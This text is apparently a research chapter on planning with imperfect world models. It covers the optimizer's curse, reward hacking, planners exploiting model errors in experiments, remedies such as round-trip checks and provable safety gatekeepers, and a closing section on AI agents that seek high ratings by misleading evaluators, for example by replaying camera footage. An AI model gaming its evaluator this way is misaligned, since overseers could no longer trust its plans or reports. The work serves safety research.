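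Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, in which the decision-maker starts from what plans of this kind are usually worth and treats the forecast as evidence that may be weak. In the example with 100 plans, the correction halves every predicted value, which removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. It changes the choice only if the model is less reliable about some plans than about others. Suppose plan A has a predicted value of 3 with a standard error of 0.5, and plan B has a predicted value of 5 with a standard error of 3. The corrected values are 2.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so A is the better choice.

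This requires knowing how unreliable each forecast is. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, points out that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can use the forecasts themselves to estimate how much true values vary. But this analysis can't reveal that the world model is badly wrong about a kind of plan nobody has ever tried.

### When a few errors are enormous

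Normally distributed errors are less of a problem for planners, because very large ones almost never happen. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of more and more extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose the size of an error exceeds *x* with probability 1/x³, for any *x* above 1, and errors are as likely to be negative as positive. Their standard deviation is about 1.7. A planner searches a million plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that plan would have a predicted value of 9.7 and a true value of 2.4. With the heavy-tailed errors, its predicted value averages more than 100, and its true value is about 0.05, barely better than a plan picked at random. Almost no plan is worth as much as 10, so a predicted value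 of 100 shows that the model has made a huge error and is almost no evidence of the plan's true value.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result by keeping only the options whose predicted value exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails, the average true value of the remaining options falls back to the average of all the options. In that case, more search helps at first, but the gains are later lost. If the errors are independent and their tails are thin enough, as with normally distributed errors, the average true value rises without limit, provided that true values have no upper limit.

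The good result depends on errors being independent of true values, an assumption Kwa and colleagues expect to fail in practice. In their example, errors are light-tailed and average zero for plans of any given value, and true values are again standard normal. The model predicts perfectly for plans worth more than 1 or less than −1, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre plans in between. The highest forecasts then all belong to mediocre plans, because a very large error is more likely than an equally large true value. Kwa and colleagues say that the selected plan's true value tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, since the better mediocre plans need slightly smaller errors to get the highest forecasts, but they are right that even unlimited search fails to find the excellent plans.

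This seems a realistic worry for world models, because a model's predictions are probably accurate for good plans that people have often carried out and inaccurate for strange ones.

Developers often try to avoid extreme errors by keeping a system close to its original behaviour. RLHF usually includes a penalty on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new distribution of behaviour is from the old one. Kwa and colleagues show that this fails if the errors are heavy-tailed. With the 1/x³ errors, a policy could behave as before except in one case out of 100, when it does something with a predicted value above 1,000. The average prediction would rise by about 10 or more, and the KL divergence would be roughly 0.16. If the policy instead did something with a predicted value above 1,000,000 in one case out of 100,000, the average would rise by at least as much, but the divergence would be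 only about 0.0003. The same rise in the average prediction therefore incurs a smaller penalty when it comes from rarer, more extreme errors, and the true value doesn't improve in either case.

Capping the predicted value would prevent this. The vault task already has a cap, because no plan can be worth more than 1. In other tasks, a cap would be a mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its rewards stopped at a fixed limit.

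They tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring. But these models score text and don't predict the consequences of plans, so the results are little evidence about the errors of world models.

### Two plans in the wrong order

An overestimate does no harm if it leaves the order of the plans unchanged. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines model exploitation by order alone. Write J(π) for a policy's value in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) for its value in the world model. The model is *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

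J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In other words, the model ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round. The results exclude two uninteresting cases. One is a *trivial* environment or model, in which every policy has the same value. The other is an *equivalent* model, which ranks all the policies in the correct order even if it gets their values wrong.

The definition adapts one from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They studied the case where the predictions are right but the reward is only a stand-in for the true one. They call the two rewards *hackable* if one ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the other.

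In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, this stand-in reward is unhackable, because it misses some differences between policies but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth 1 and they are worth 2.

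The safe version works only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also clean a room some of the time, the stand-in reward can rank a worse plan above a better one. Cleaning only the attic, 90% of the time, gets a stand-in reward of 0.9 and is actually worth 0.9. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic 80% of the time, gets a lower stand-in reward of 0.8 but is actually worth 1.8.

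Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If the set of policies contains an *open subset*, meaning that it includes some policy and every slight variation in that policy's action probabilities, then any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends this to world models. The proof is easiest for the set of all *non-stationary* policies, which may act differently at different times. If no policy is best in both the model and reality, the model's best policy and the real best policy form a misordered pair. The same holds for the worst policies if none is worst in both. Otherwise, each set of values can be rescaled so that the shared worst policy is at 0 and the shared best policy is at 1. A model that isn't equivalent must give some policy a different position from its real one, say 0.6 instead of 0.4. A policy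 that tosses a fair coin at the start, then follows either the best policy or the worst one, is at 0.5 on both scales, so it is better than that policy in reality but worse in the model.

Stationary policies, which always respond to a given state with the same action probabilities, need a different argument, because mixing two of them doesn't usually give another stationary policy. The proof for rewards doesn't carry over either, because it relies on a policy's value being linear in the rewards, and value isn't linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof uses small changes to policies in an open subset. If some change raises a policy's real value and lowers its predicted value, the model ranks two nearby policies in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the model is equivalent. So on any set of stationary policies that contains an open subset, every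 world model that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable.

Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because these sets contain open subsets too.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some non-trivial and non-equivalent stand-in reward is unhackable. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that excludes a degenerate case.) World models have no such guarantee. The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward in both states, one in only one state, and one in neither. The policies rank in the same order whatever the transition probabilities are, so all possible models are equivalent.

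The counterexample is a case in which no model can be exploited, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that exploitation persists in finite sets. The simulation lemma gives finite sets some protection. If the model's error in valuing each policy is less than half the smallest difference in true value between any two policies, it can't put any pair in the wrong order.

That condition is hard to meet when there are many plans. A vault with 20 switches has 2²⁰ possible settings, or about a million. If their true values all differ and lie between 0 and 1, at least two are within a millionth of each other. Ranking them all correctly would take a nearly perfect model.

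The paper also proves that any exploitable world model corresponds to a hackable reward. If the model misorders two policies, some stand-in reward misorders the same two in the real environment. But wrong rewards can also cause misorderings that wrong predictions can't. Suppose the true reward is for pressing a left-hand button and the stand-in is for pressing a right-hand one. These rewards are hackable, but no error about what happens after a press can change how often a policy presses each button.

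### The safe horizon

A model that reverses two nearly equal plans does little harm, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a weaker standard. A model is *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies π and π′, π is really better than π′ by more than ε, but the model ranks π′ above π by more than ε.

Lobel and Parr's limit then tells us how far ahead a model can look without this happening. With rewards between 0 and 1 and δ defined as before, no such pair exists if the effective horizon is at most

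H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a model with δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11. With a horizon of 11 steps or fewer, the model can't score one plan more than 1 above another that is actually better by more than 1.

This horizon grows more slowly than the model's error shrinks. It is about 33 at δ = 0.001 and 101 at δ = 0.0001, so cutting the error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, makes the horizon only about nine times longer. This is partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the total possible reward grows with the horizon. If the designer instead tolerates a reversal worth 10% of the largest possible total, the same formula gives a horizon of about 12 for δ = 0.01 and about 112 for δ = 0.001, so cutting the error tenfold makes the horizon nearly ten times longer.

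Both this result and the limit it comes from are tight. Suppose a vault has two locks. One is perfect, the other gives thieves a 1% chance each night of taking the diamond for good, and the model swaps them. The planner then picks the bad lock, because the model gives each lock the other's value, even though it misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step. The good lock is worth 11 and the bad one 10 at a horizon of 11, but 100 and about 50 at a horizon of 100.

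Most models aren't wrong in such an unlucky way. The paper compares the limit with the actual reversals for a simple family of policies in an environment with three states and an effective horizon of 10. One world model, with δ = 0.64, reversed the order of policies whose true values differed by up to 4.35, about half of the 8.52 that the theorem allows. Another was less accurate, with δ = 0.81, but its largest reversal was only 0.66, when the theorem allowed 8.79. A third mixed all the real probabilities with random guessing, which gave δ = 0.14, and it ranked the whole family correctly. So the size of a model's errors limits how large its reversals can be, but is a poor predictor of how large they will be.

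### From a misordered pair to a bad choice

Planning with an imperfect model can still find the best plan. The theorems prove only that at least one pair of policies is in the wrong order, and a planner uses only the top of the ranking. Suppose three plans are worth 10, 2 and 1, and the model predicts 10, 1 and 2. The model is exploitable because it reverses the second and third plans, but the planner still picks the first, which is the best.

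Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, and they call their own definition arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes it as particularly strict. Some misordered pairs include policies that no search would find. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank that policy too low.

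The result for nearly optimal policies is less worrying than it sounds. If "nearly optimal" means that a policy's true value is within ε of the best, then choosing the wrong one loses at most ε in value. The result would be worrying if "nearly optimal" meant nearly optimal *according to the model*, because those policies might be terrible in reality, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

For the planner to choose badly, a further premise is needed. Let *p** be the best plan, *q* a worse one, and X(p) the amount by which the model overrates a plan *p*. The planner ranks *q* above *p** only if

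X(q) − X(p*) > V(p*) − V(q)

So the search has to reach a plan that is much worse than the best one, and the model has to overrate that plan by more than the gap between them. The guard dog plan met this condition. It was 0.30 worse than locking the door, but the model overrated it by 0.35 and correctly predicted the result of locking the door.

If the model overrates or underrates each plan by at most *e*, the chosen plan is at most 2*e* worse than the best. The gap reaches 2*e* when the model underrates the best plan by *e* and overrates the chosen one by *e*. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* adds that the planner is certain to choose the best plan if it beats the second-best by more than 2*e*.

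These guarantees become uninformative even when the model's error per step is small. Suppose a task is scored from 0 to 1 on its final result alone, and a plan has 50 steps. If the model misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability per step, *e* is at most 0.05, and the chosen plan is within 0.1 of the best. If it misplaces up to 1%, *e* can be 0.5, and the chosen plan is only guaranteed to be within 1 of the best, which is true of every plan.

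A planner with an imperfect world model may still choose well. Errors that affect all plans equally don't change their ranking, and a planner that compares five familiar plans has few chances to find a badly overrated one. It is more likely to find one when it searches millions of plans, or when the model's errors are largest for strange plans that nobody has tried.

We can't tell from exploitability which of these situations we are in. On a rich enough set of policies, a model is exploitable whether its worst reversal makes the outcome a millionth worse or it recommends the bad lock. The model and planner determine whether the search reaches plans that are both bad and badly overrated, and we can only find out by carrying out the chosen plans and comparing the results with the forecasts.

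## Experiments and remedies in planning with learned world models

Researchers can easily compare forecasts with results in video games and simulated robots, where a failed plan does no harm and the simulator gives the true outcome. Their experiments show that planners exploit the mistakes of learned world models, but far more in some settings than in others.

### Agents that exploited a model's mistakes

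In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained two networks on the recordings. One compressed each picture into 64 numbers, and the other predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together the networks imitated the game, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller to survive inside the imitation.

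In early experiments, the controller found two tricks that don't work in the real game. It could move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rounds, and when a fireball did start to form, it could move so that the fireball vanished.

Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder to find by adding randomness to the learned game. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness. The table gives the average scores of controllers trained at different temperatures.

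| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves score about 210 in the real game, so the controllers that were forecast to score almost perfectly did no better than chance. Exploitation explains only part of this failure. At a temperature of 0.10, the learned monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, so the controller has nothing to learn and no need to exploit the model's errors. Choosing the right temperature also required scores from the real game.

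*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared planning with learned models to planning with the true simulator for five simulated bodies. For the most complicated body, a humanoid, the planner found a sequence of actions that made it float in mid-air in the learned model's predictions. None of the trained models was good enough to control the humanoid.

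On the other four bodies, planning with a learned model earned almost as much reward as planning with the simulator. But in a task where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, the planner sometimes tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model correctly predicted collisions between the ball and the cup for ordinary sequences of actions, but the planner's search found a sequence for which the model predicted no collision.

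Average prediction error was a poor guide to which models would plan well. For the ball and cup, the model that worked had about ten times the error of one that didn't. Planning doesn't require predicting exactly how the ball bounces, but it does require a model in which the ball can't go through the cup. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) likewise warns against inferring a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone.

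### When more search makes a plan worse

Many recent world models use a network to turn each picture into a list of features, then predict the features of later pictures rather than the pictures themselves. People set the goal by supplying a picture of it. A plan's *predicted cost* is the distance between the features the model predicts for the end of the plan and those of the goal picture.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested three publicly released models of this kind: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Its main planner was the *cross-entropy method* (CEM).

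1. Draw 300 random sequences of 25 actions.
2. Predict the cost of each and keep the 30 with the lowest.
3. Draw 300 new sequences that resemble those 30.
4. After 30 rounds, return the average of the sequences the search has settled on.

Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. With DINO-WM, the plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the true cost, measured from where the agent actually ended up, fell at first and then rose.

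Two other tasks showed the same pattern more weakly. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success fell from a peak of 68% to 64%. On TwoRoom, another task with a door, success fell from 80% to 77%.

In later rounds, the planner compares sequences that all have low predicted costs, so the model's errors affect the ranking more. When Tian and colleagues carried out 50 candidate sequences from a single round on Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20.

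They call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them. To compare planners, they counted the problems that each planner solved after at least one round, and calculated the share of those that its final plan failed to solve. They did this for 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, which also samples many sequences and refines them.

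| Task and world model | Solved problems lost with CEM | Solved problems lost with MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher, LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | not tested |
| Cube, LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PushT, LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | not tested |
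| PushT, JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | not tested |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | not tested |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | not tested |

Six of the 13 lost 8% or less, including two that lost nothing. All three models did well on PushT, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into place. On Wall, the share lost ranged from 14% to 68%, depending on the model and planner.

These shares overstate how much a planner could gain by stopping early. With DINO-WM and CEM, 122 of 148 Wall problems had a successful plan after some round, but no round solved more than 56% of them. Some of the 122 successes may have been due to luck.

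The worst result, for DINO-WM on Wall, also has a cause in the released training data. An action moves the agent two units in the pictures but only one unit in the stored positions. The model therefore underestimated how far actions move the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, the final plan's success rose from 39% to 82%, and the share lost fell from 52% to 5%.

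The Wall figures are therefore weak evidence of how often planners exploit models trained on good data. But the model's ordinary test error looked normal, so the usual check would not have revealed the labelling mistake. LeWM also lost 47% of its solved problems on Reacher, a jointed-arm task for which Tian and colleagues report no labelling mistake.

An evaluator who looks only at the forecast can barely tell failing plans from working ones. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this on problems that an earlier round had solved. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, barely better than guessing (0.5). The distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing, and the best of the other scores based on the forecast reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The planner keeps plans whose forecasts end at the goal, so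 the failing plans have convincing forecasts too.

### Reading the actions back

A plan also contains actions, which should match the changes that the model predicts. Tian and colleagues test this with a *round-trip check*. They train a small network, *g*, on real pictures to infer which actions lead from one picture to another, then apply *g* to the predicted states and compare the inferred actions with the planned ones.

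The tested models predict one state for every block of five actions. Many blocks connect the same two states, since going up and then right ends in the same place as going right and then up. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, it recovered this sum almost perfectly, while a network that estimated each action separately did no better than guessing the average.

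Write ẑ_t for the predicted state before block *t*, a_t for the sum of the planned actions in that block, and *n* for the number of blocks. The mismatch of a plan *p* is

r(p) = (1/n) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − a_t‖²

The planner then minimises the predicted cost plus λ · r(p), where λ sets the weight of the mismatch. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.02 and a good one 0.05. In every block of the bad plan, the actions add up to a push of 10, but the predicted states look like the result of a push of 4, so its mismatch is 36. The good plan is off by 1 in every block, so its mismatch is 1. With λ = 0.01, the bad plan's cost becomes 0.38 and the good plan's 0.06, and the planner picks the good one. More generally, the check reverses a wrong choice if

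λ · [r(bad) − r(good)] > ĉ(good) − ĉ(bad)

where ĉ is the predicted cost.

The table shows how often CEM succeeded with DINO-WM on Wall and with LeWM on the other two tasks. In the lower rows, the agent could look at where it had ended up and plan again.

| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| One plan with the check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Replanning | 88% | 70% | 85% |
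| Replanning with the check | 89% | 81% | 87% |

The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time and raised MPPI's success on Wall with JEPA-WM from 56% to 94%. All seven planners that had lost at least 14% of their solved problems improved, five of them by a statistically significant amount.

The planners that had lost little did not improve significantly with the check, and some did worse. JEPA-WM's success rate on PushT fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first trying a planner on about 50 problems to see whether it needs the check. The trial requires carrying out the planner's plans, including the bad ones.

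The check works only if a bad plan's forecast fits its actions worse than a good plan's does. If a model left out a wall, each predicted step through the missing wall could match the planned action perfectly. Because the planner now searches for plans that pass the check, it could also exploit errors in *g*. On Wall, the final plan still failed on 10% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

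### Wrong scores and missed plans

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguish this from a scoring failure by having the model score a solution known to work. If the model scores it better than every plan the planner tried, the search is at fault; otherwise, the scoring is.

On PushT, the search caused 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the scoring caused every failure. Jia and colleagues found that the distance to the goal picture separated successes from failures on Metaworld well when they computed it from the real result (an AUROC of 0.94), but hardly at all when they computed it from the predicted result (0.54).

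They also blame the search for 19 of 25 failures on Wall, where Tian and colleagues blame the model's errors. Both explanations can be right about the same failure. Suppose the model predicts a cost of 0.05 for the final plan, which fails, 0.10 for an earlier plan that worked, and 0.01 for the known solution. The model wrongly ranks the final plan above the earlier one, but the planner would have chosen the known solution if the search had found it.

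The remedy depends on what caused the failure. Jia and colleagues found that a search four times larger improved real results only where the search had been at fault. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, they also averaged the actions from the 30 recorded demonstrations that best matched the start and goal, and carried out the result without using the model. This solved 127 tasks, compared with at most 87 when they used the model to choose among the demonstrations.

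A planner can fail even with a perfect world model. *IMWM* (2026) describes an experiment in which the true environment replaced the learned predictor and the rest of the planner stayed the same. Results barely improved, and on one task they got worse.

In other cases the model's forecasts are clearly the main problem. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained a small world model on 206 demonstrations of the block-pushing task. The model predicted the results of the demonstrators' actions well, but for random actions its error was slightly larger than the error from assuming that the agent did nothing.

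Pandya then added *counterfactual* data by restarting the simulator at moments from the demonstrations and trying altered actions. Accuracy on the demonstrators' actions hardly changed, but the error in the block's predicted position after ten random actions fell from 14.8 pixels to 7.1. The largest share of the target that the block covered at any moment rose from 43.8% to 78.4%. Before the extra data, planning had done much worse than the same model acting without planning.

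The forecasts for the chosen plans were still far too optimistic. On average, the plans made 1.2 pixels of progress, compared with a forecast of 10.9. When Pandya scored the same kinds of candidates with the true simulator, coverage rose by 12.2 points. Using the simulator only to propose better candidates made no detectable difference.

A simple imitator of the demonstrations, with no world model, covered 78.3% of the target, about as much as the improved planner. In a separate door-opening task, extra data raised the planner's success rate from 78.6% to 88.2%, but an imitator reached 98.6%. People can often demonstrate how to open a door, so imitation is an alternative there. Imitation is less useful when nobody knows a good plan, which is when a planner would be most valuable. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any moment, and a physical robot can't do that.

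### What the other remedies assume

Developers can train several models, called an ensemble, and compare their forecasts. The PETS method averages the predicted rewards. MOPO and MOReL subtract a penalty where the models disagree, which is a form of pessimism.

The guard dog plan really keeps the diamond safe 60% of the time. Suppose five models give it a 99%, 99%, 97%, 95% and 70% chance of success, and all five give the lock plan 90%. The dog plan's average is 92%, so a planner that uses averages still picks it. But its forecasts have a standard deviation of 11 points. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the dog plan's score falls to 81% while the lock plan's stays at 90%, so the planner picks the lock.

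This assumes that the models disagree where they are wrong. If all five had learned from recordings in which no thief brought a sausage, all five might give the dog 95%. On Wall, where the training data contained the same mistake throughout, penalising disagreement among five models raised success to only 61%, while the round-trip check raised it to 76%. Lutter and colleagues found that an ensemble doubled the reward in the ball-and-cup task and added up to 20% elsewhere for one type of model, but concluded that ensembles aren't enough to prevent exploitation.

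Pessimism also rules out some good options. A planner that avoids everything on which its models' predictions differ will reject an excellent new lock as well as the dog, because the models have little data on either.

One remedy is to keep rollouts short, where a *rollout* is a model's step-by-step prediction of what follows from a series of actions. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, put the reasonable limit at around 15 to 20 steps for models like theirs. Stopping there keeps errors from building up, but it relies on a plan's faults appearing within those steps, or on something else to estimate what happens afterwards. For example, a plan that gives a contractor a key to the vault looks fine in a 15-step rollout if the theft happens at step 200.

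Schiewer and colleagues tried to look further ahead by stacking models, so that one step of the upper model covered several steps of the lower one. To do this, they compressed short series of actions into single abstract actions. The upper agent then found abstract actions that corresponded to nothing in the training data and exploited the upper model's wrong predictions about them. The system didn't outperform ordinary methods.

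In ordinary training, when an agent exploits a mistake in its world model, it soon tries the same actions in the real environment, where they fail, and the model learns from the failure. Schiewer and colleagues explain that this worked badly for their upper model because the agent could keep proposing abstract actions that no real series of actions would produce. The method also assumes that developers can accept the failures.

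### Replanning and irreversible steps

An agent that replans carries out the first part of a plan, observes the result and plans again from there. This can make up for a poor model or a poor search. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that planning once instead of replanning cut success from 89.6% to 61.8% in a maze and from 36.1% to 12.5% in the block-pushing task, with the same small search each time. On Wall, planning just once more raised the success rate of Tian and colleagues' basic planner to 88%.

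Replanning works only if the agent can see that something has gone wrong and can still fix it. The agent can't see the problem if a looped recording hides the theft. In most of these experiments, the agent can fix its mistakes. An agent on the wrong side of the wall can walk back through the door, and one that has pushed a block too far left can push it back.

Suppose a plan in the vault drops the diamond down a chute. The model predicts a 95% chance that it lands in a safe, but the real chance is 60%. If it lands in the sewer, replanning from there won't get it back. A hit in the fireball game also can't be undone, because it ends the round. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller responded to every new picture in the real game, but it had learned in a game without real dangers and couldn't recover from a hit.

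If each step has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, an agent that can't repair mistakes completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time. If replanning lets it repair nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of an unrepairable one falls to 0.1% per step, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, however, its success rate falls back to about 37%, even with replanning.

A planner can avoid steps that can't be undone, or have a person check them first, but it has to predict which steps those are with the same world model it uses to plan. Waiting can also be irreversible, for example while a thief is leaving with the diamond.

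Replanning also limits what an evaluator's approval covers. If an agent replans after every step, someone who approves its 100-step plan has approved only the first step. To evaluate the later steps, they would have to judge each new plan as it appears, or judge the whole system as a policy.

### Proofs about a world model

Another approach is to prove that a plan is safe before anyone carries it out. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name *Guaranteed Safe AI*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the aim as AI systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a probability that developers can guarantee. The approach requires a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that, according to the model, the system will produce only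 those outcomes.

One kind of proof uses a function B that gives every state a danger score between 0 and 1, with harmful states scoring 1. If the expected score never rises from one step to the next under the model, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at most B(s₀), the score of the starting state. Finding such a function may take a huge search, but checking it can be much easier, so an AI system could search for the function and a small, trusted program could check it.

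The proof holds in the model. If the model misplaces up to δ of the probability at each step, the real expected score can rise by up to δ per step, and the guarantee over H steps becomes

P(harm) ≤ B(s₀) + Hδ

With B(s₀) = 0.001, the proof shows that the risk in the model is at most 0.1%. With δ = 0.001 and 50 steps, it shows only that the real risk is at most 5.1%. Of that bound, 5 percentage points come from the model's possible errors (50 × 0.001). A better proof can't reduce that part, and only evidence about the world can show how large δ is.

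The main objection to such guarantees is that the world model may be wrong, and search makes this problem more serious. A planner that keeps trying plans until one passes the verifier may find a plan that passes because the model is wrong about it, so the plan may be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

Supporters of this approach can reply that the guarantee doesn't have to rely on a single model. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* proposes a research programme that aims to handle uncertainty even where nobody can give a single probability. A verifier could require a plan to be safe according to every model in a set. If the models' estimates of the chance of a theft ranged from 5% to 15%, the guarantee would be that the chance is at most 15%. The guarantee holds as long as reality behaves like one of the models. A larger set is more likely to include such a model, but it also makes the guarantee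 weaker, and with a large enough set almost no plan would pass.

Ammann also proposes checking during operation whether new observations still fit the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents refine a verifiable model as they interact with the world. These are sensible additions, but like replanning, they can miss errors that no observation reveals and may detect others only after an irreversible step.

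The reply is right that a proof makes the assumptions explicit. An evaluator no longer has to follow thousands of switch settings, but does have to judge the specification and the model. Ammann acknowledges that trust then depends on both, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples in them.

The programme belongs to ARIA, a British government research agency, and Dalrymple led it for almost three years. It first aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. ARIA changed course in late 2025, explaining in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems were improving so quickly that it made more sense to build better tools for them than to develop specialised systems. It cancelled the part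 of the programme meant to develop the general-purpose workflow and moved £18 million into mathematical and software tools.

Ammann took over from Dalrymple in spring 2026. According to her May 2026 plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Software is a good place to start because programming languages have exact rules and a model of what a program does can be very accurate. Ammann also hopes to apply the tools to power grids, supply chains and clinical trials, where a model must describe weather, markets or human bodies. Success with software would show that AI systems can produce proofs on a large scale, but it would be weak evidence that anyone can build accurate enough models for the other uses.

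## What happens when an AI is trained to produce plans that are rated highly

The planners described so far had no information about where their world models were wrong, and came across the errors only by searching. A more capable agent could study how its evaluator judges plans, then write a plan that exploits the evaluator's mistakes. It would have a reason to do this if its goal were to get high ratings. Researchers call the pursuit of that goal *grader optimisation*, and some argue that developers should never try to build an agent that works this way.

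An agent can use ratings without being a grader optimiser. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds best is rating plans in order to have a good afternoon. A grader optimiser would take a pill that made a dull afternoon sound wonderful in advance, but this person wouldn't.

The evaluator can also be hypothetical. For example, an agent could aim for the rating that a wise committee would give its plan after a century of discussion. The agent can't bribe a hypothetical committee, but it can still look for a plan that would mislead the committee into giving a high rating.

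### Two agents with the same knowledge

In the vault example, locking the door keeps the diamond safe more often, but replaying an old recording gets the higher rating. An agent that knows both facts will replay the recording if it is a *rating-seeker* and lock the door if it is a *diamond-seeker*.

Neither agent has made a wrong prediction. If both learn more about cameras, the agent that seeks the diamond gets better at guarding it, and the agent that seeks high ratings gets better at faking the footage.

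The diamond-seeker can still learn from ratings. Suppose it thinks a plan has an 80% chance of working. A guard who approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones then rejects the plan. By Bayes' rule, the agent's estimate should fall to 36%. If it then finds out that the guard was looking at the wrong plan, the estimate should return to 80%. The diamond-seeker uses ratings only as evidence about the diamond, whereas the rating-seeker cares why the guard said no only because knowing could help it get a yes next time.

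### How good the evaluator would have to be

If an agent can choose between *b* actions at each of *n* steps, it has bⁿ possible plans. Suppose a fraction *q* of them are bad plans that the evaluator rates above every good one. The number of such plans is

q · bⁿ

Suppose there are ten possible actions at each step and the evaluator misjudges one plan in a trillion. We should expect 0.01 misjudged plans among the 10-step plans, so there is probably none, but 100 million among the 20-step plans. To keep the expected number below one, the error rate *q* has to be smaller than b⁻ⁿ, where b is the number of possible actions and n is the number of steps. The error rate therefore has to shrink exponentially as plans get longer.

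This calculation shows only that misleading plans exist. A blind search through a million 20-step plans would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. But an AI that seeks high ratings and understands the evaluator can use that understanding to guide its search.

Giving the AI a simpler goal doesn't solve the problem. "Keep one diamond on its pedestal" is far simpler than "make people's lives go well", but an AI that optimizes for high ratings does so with either goal, and the evaluator can still misjudge whether a plan will keep the diamond in place.

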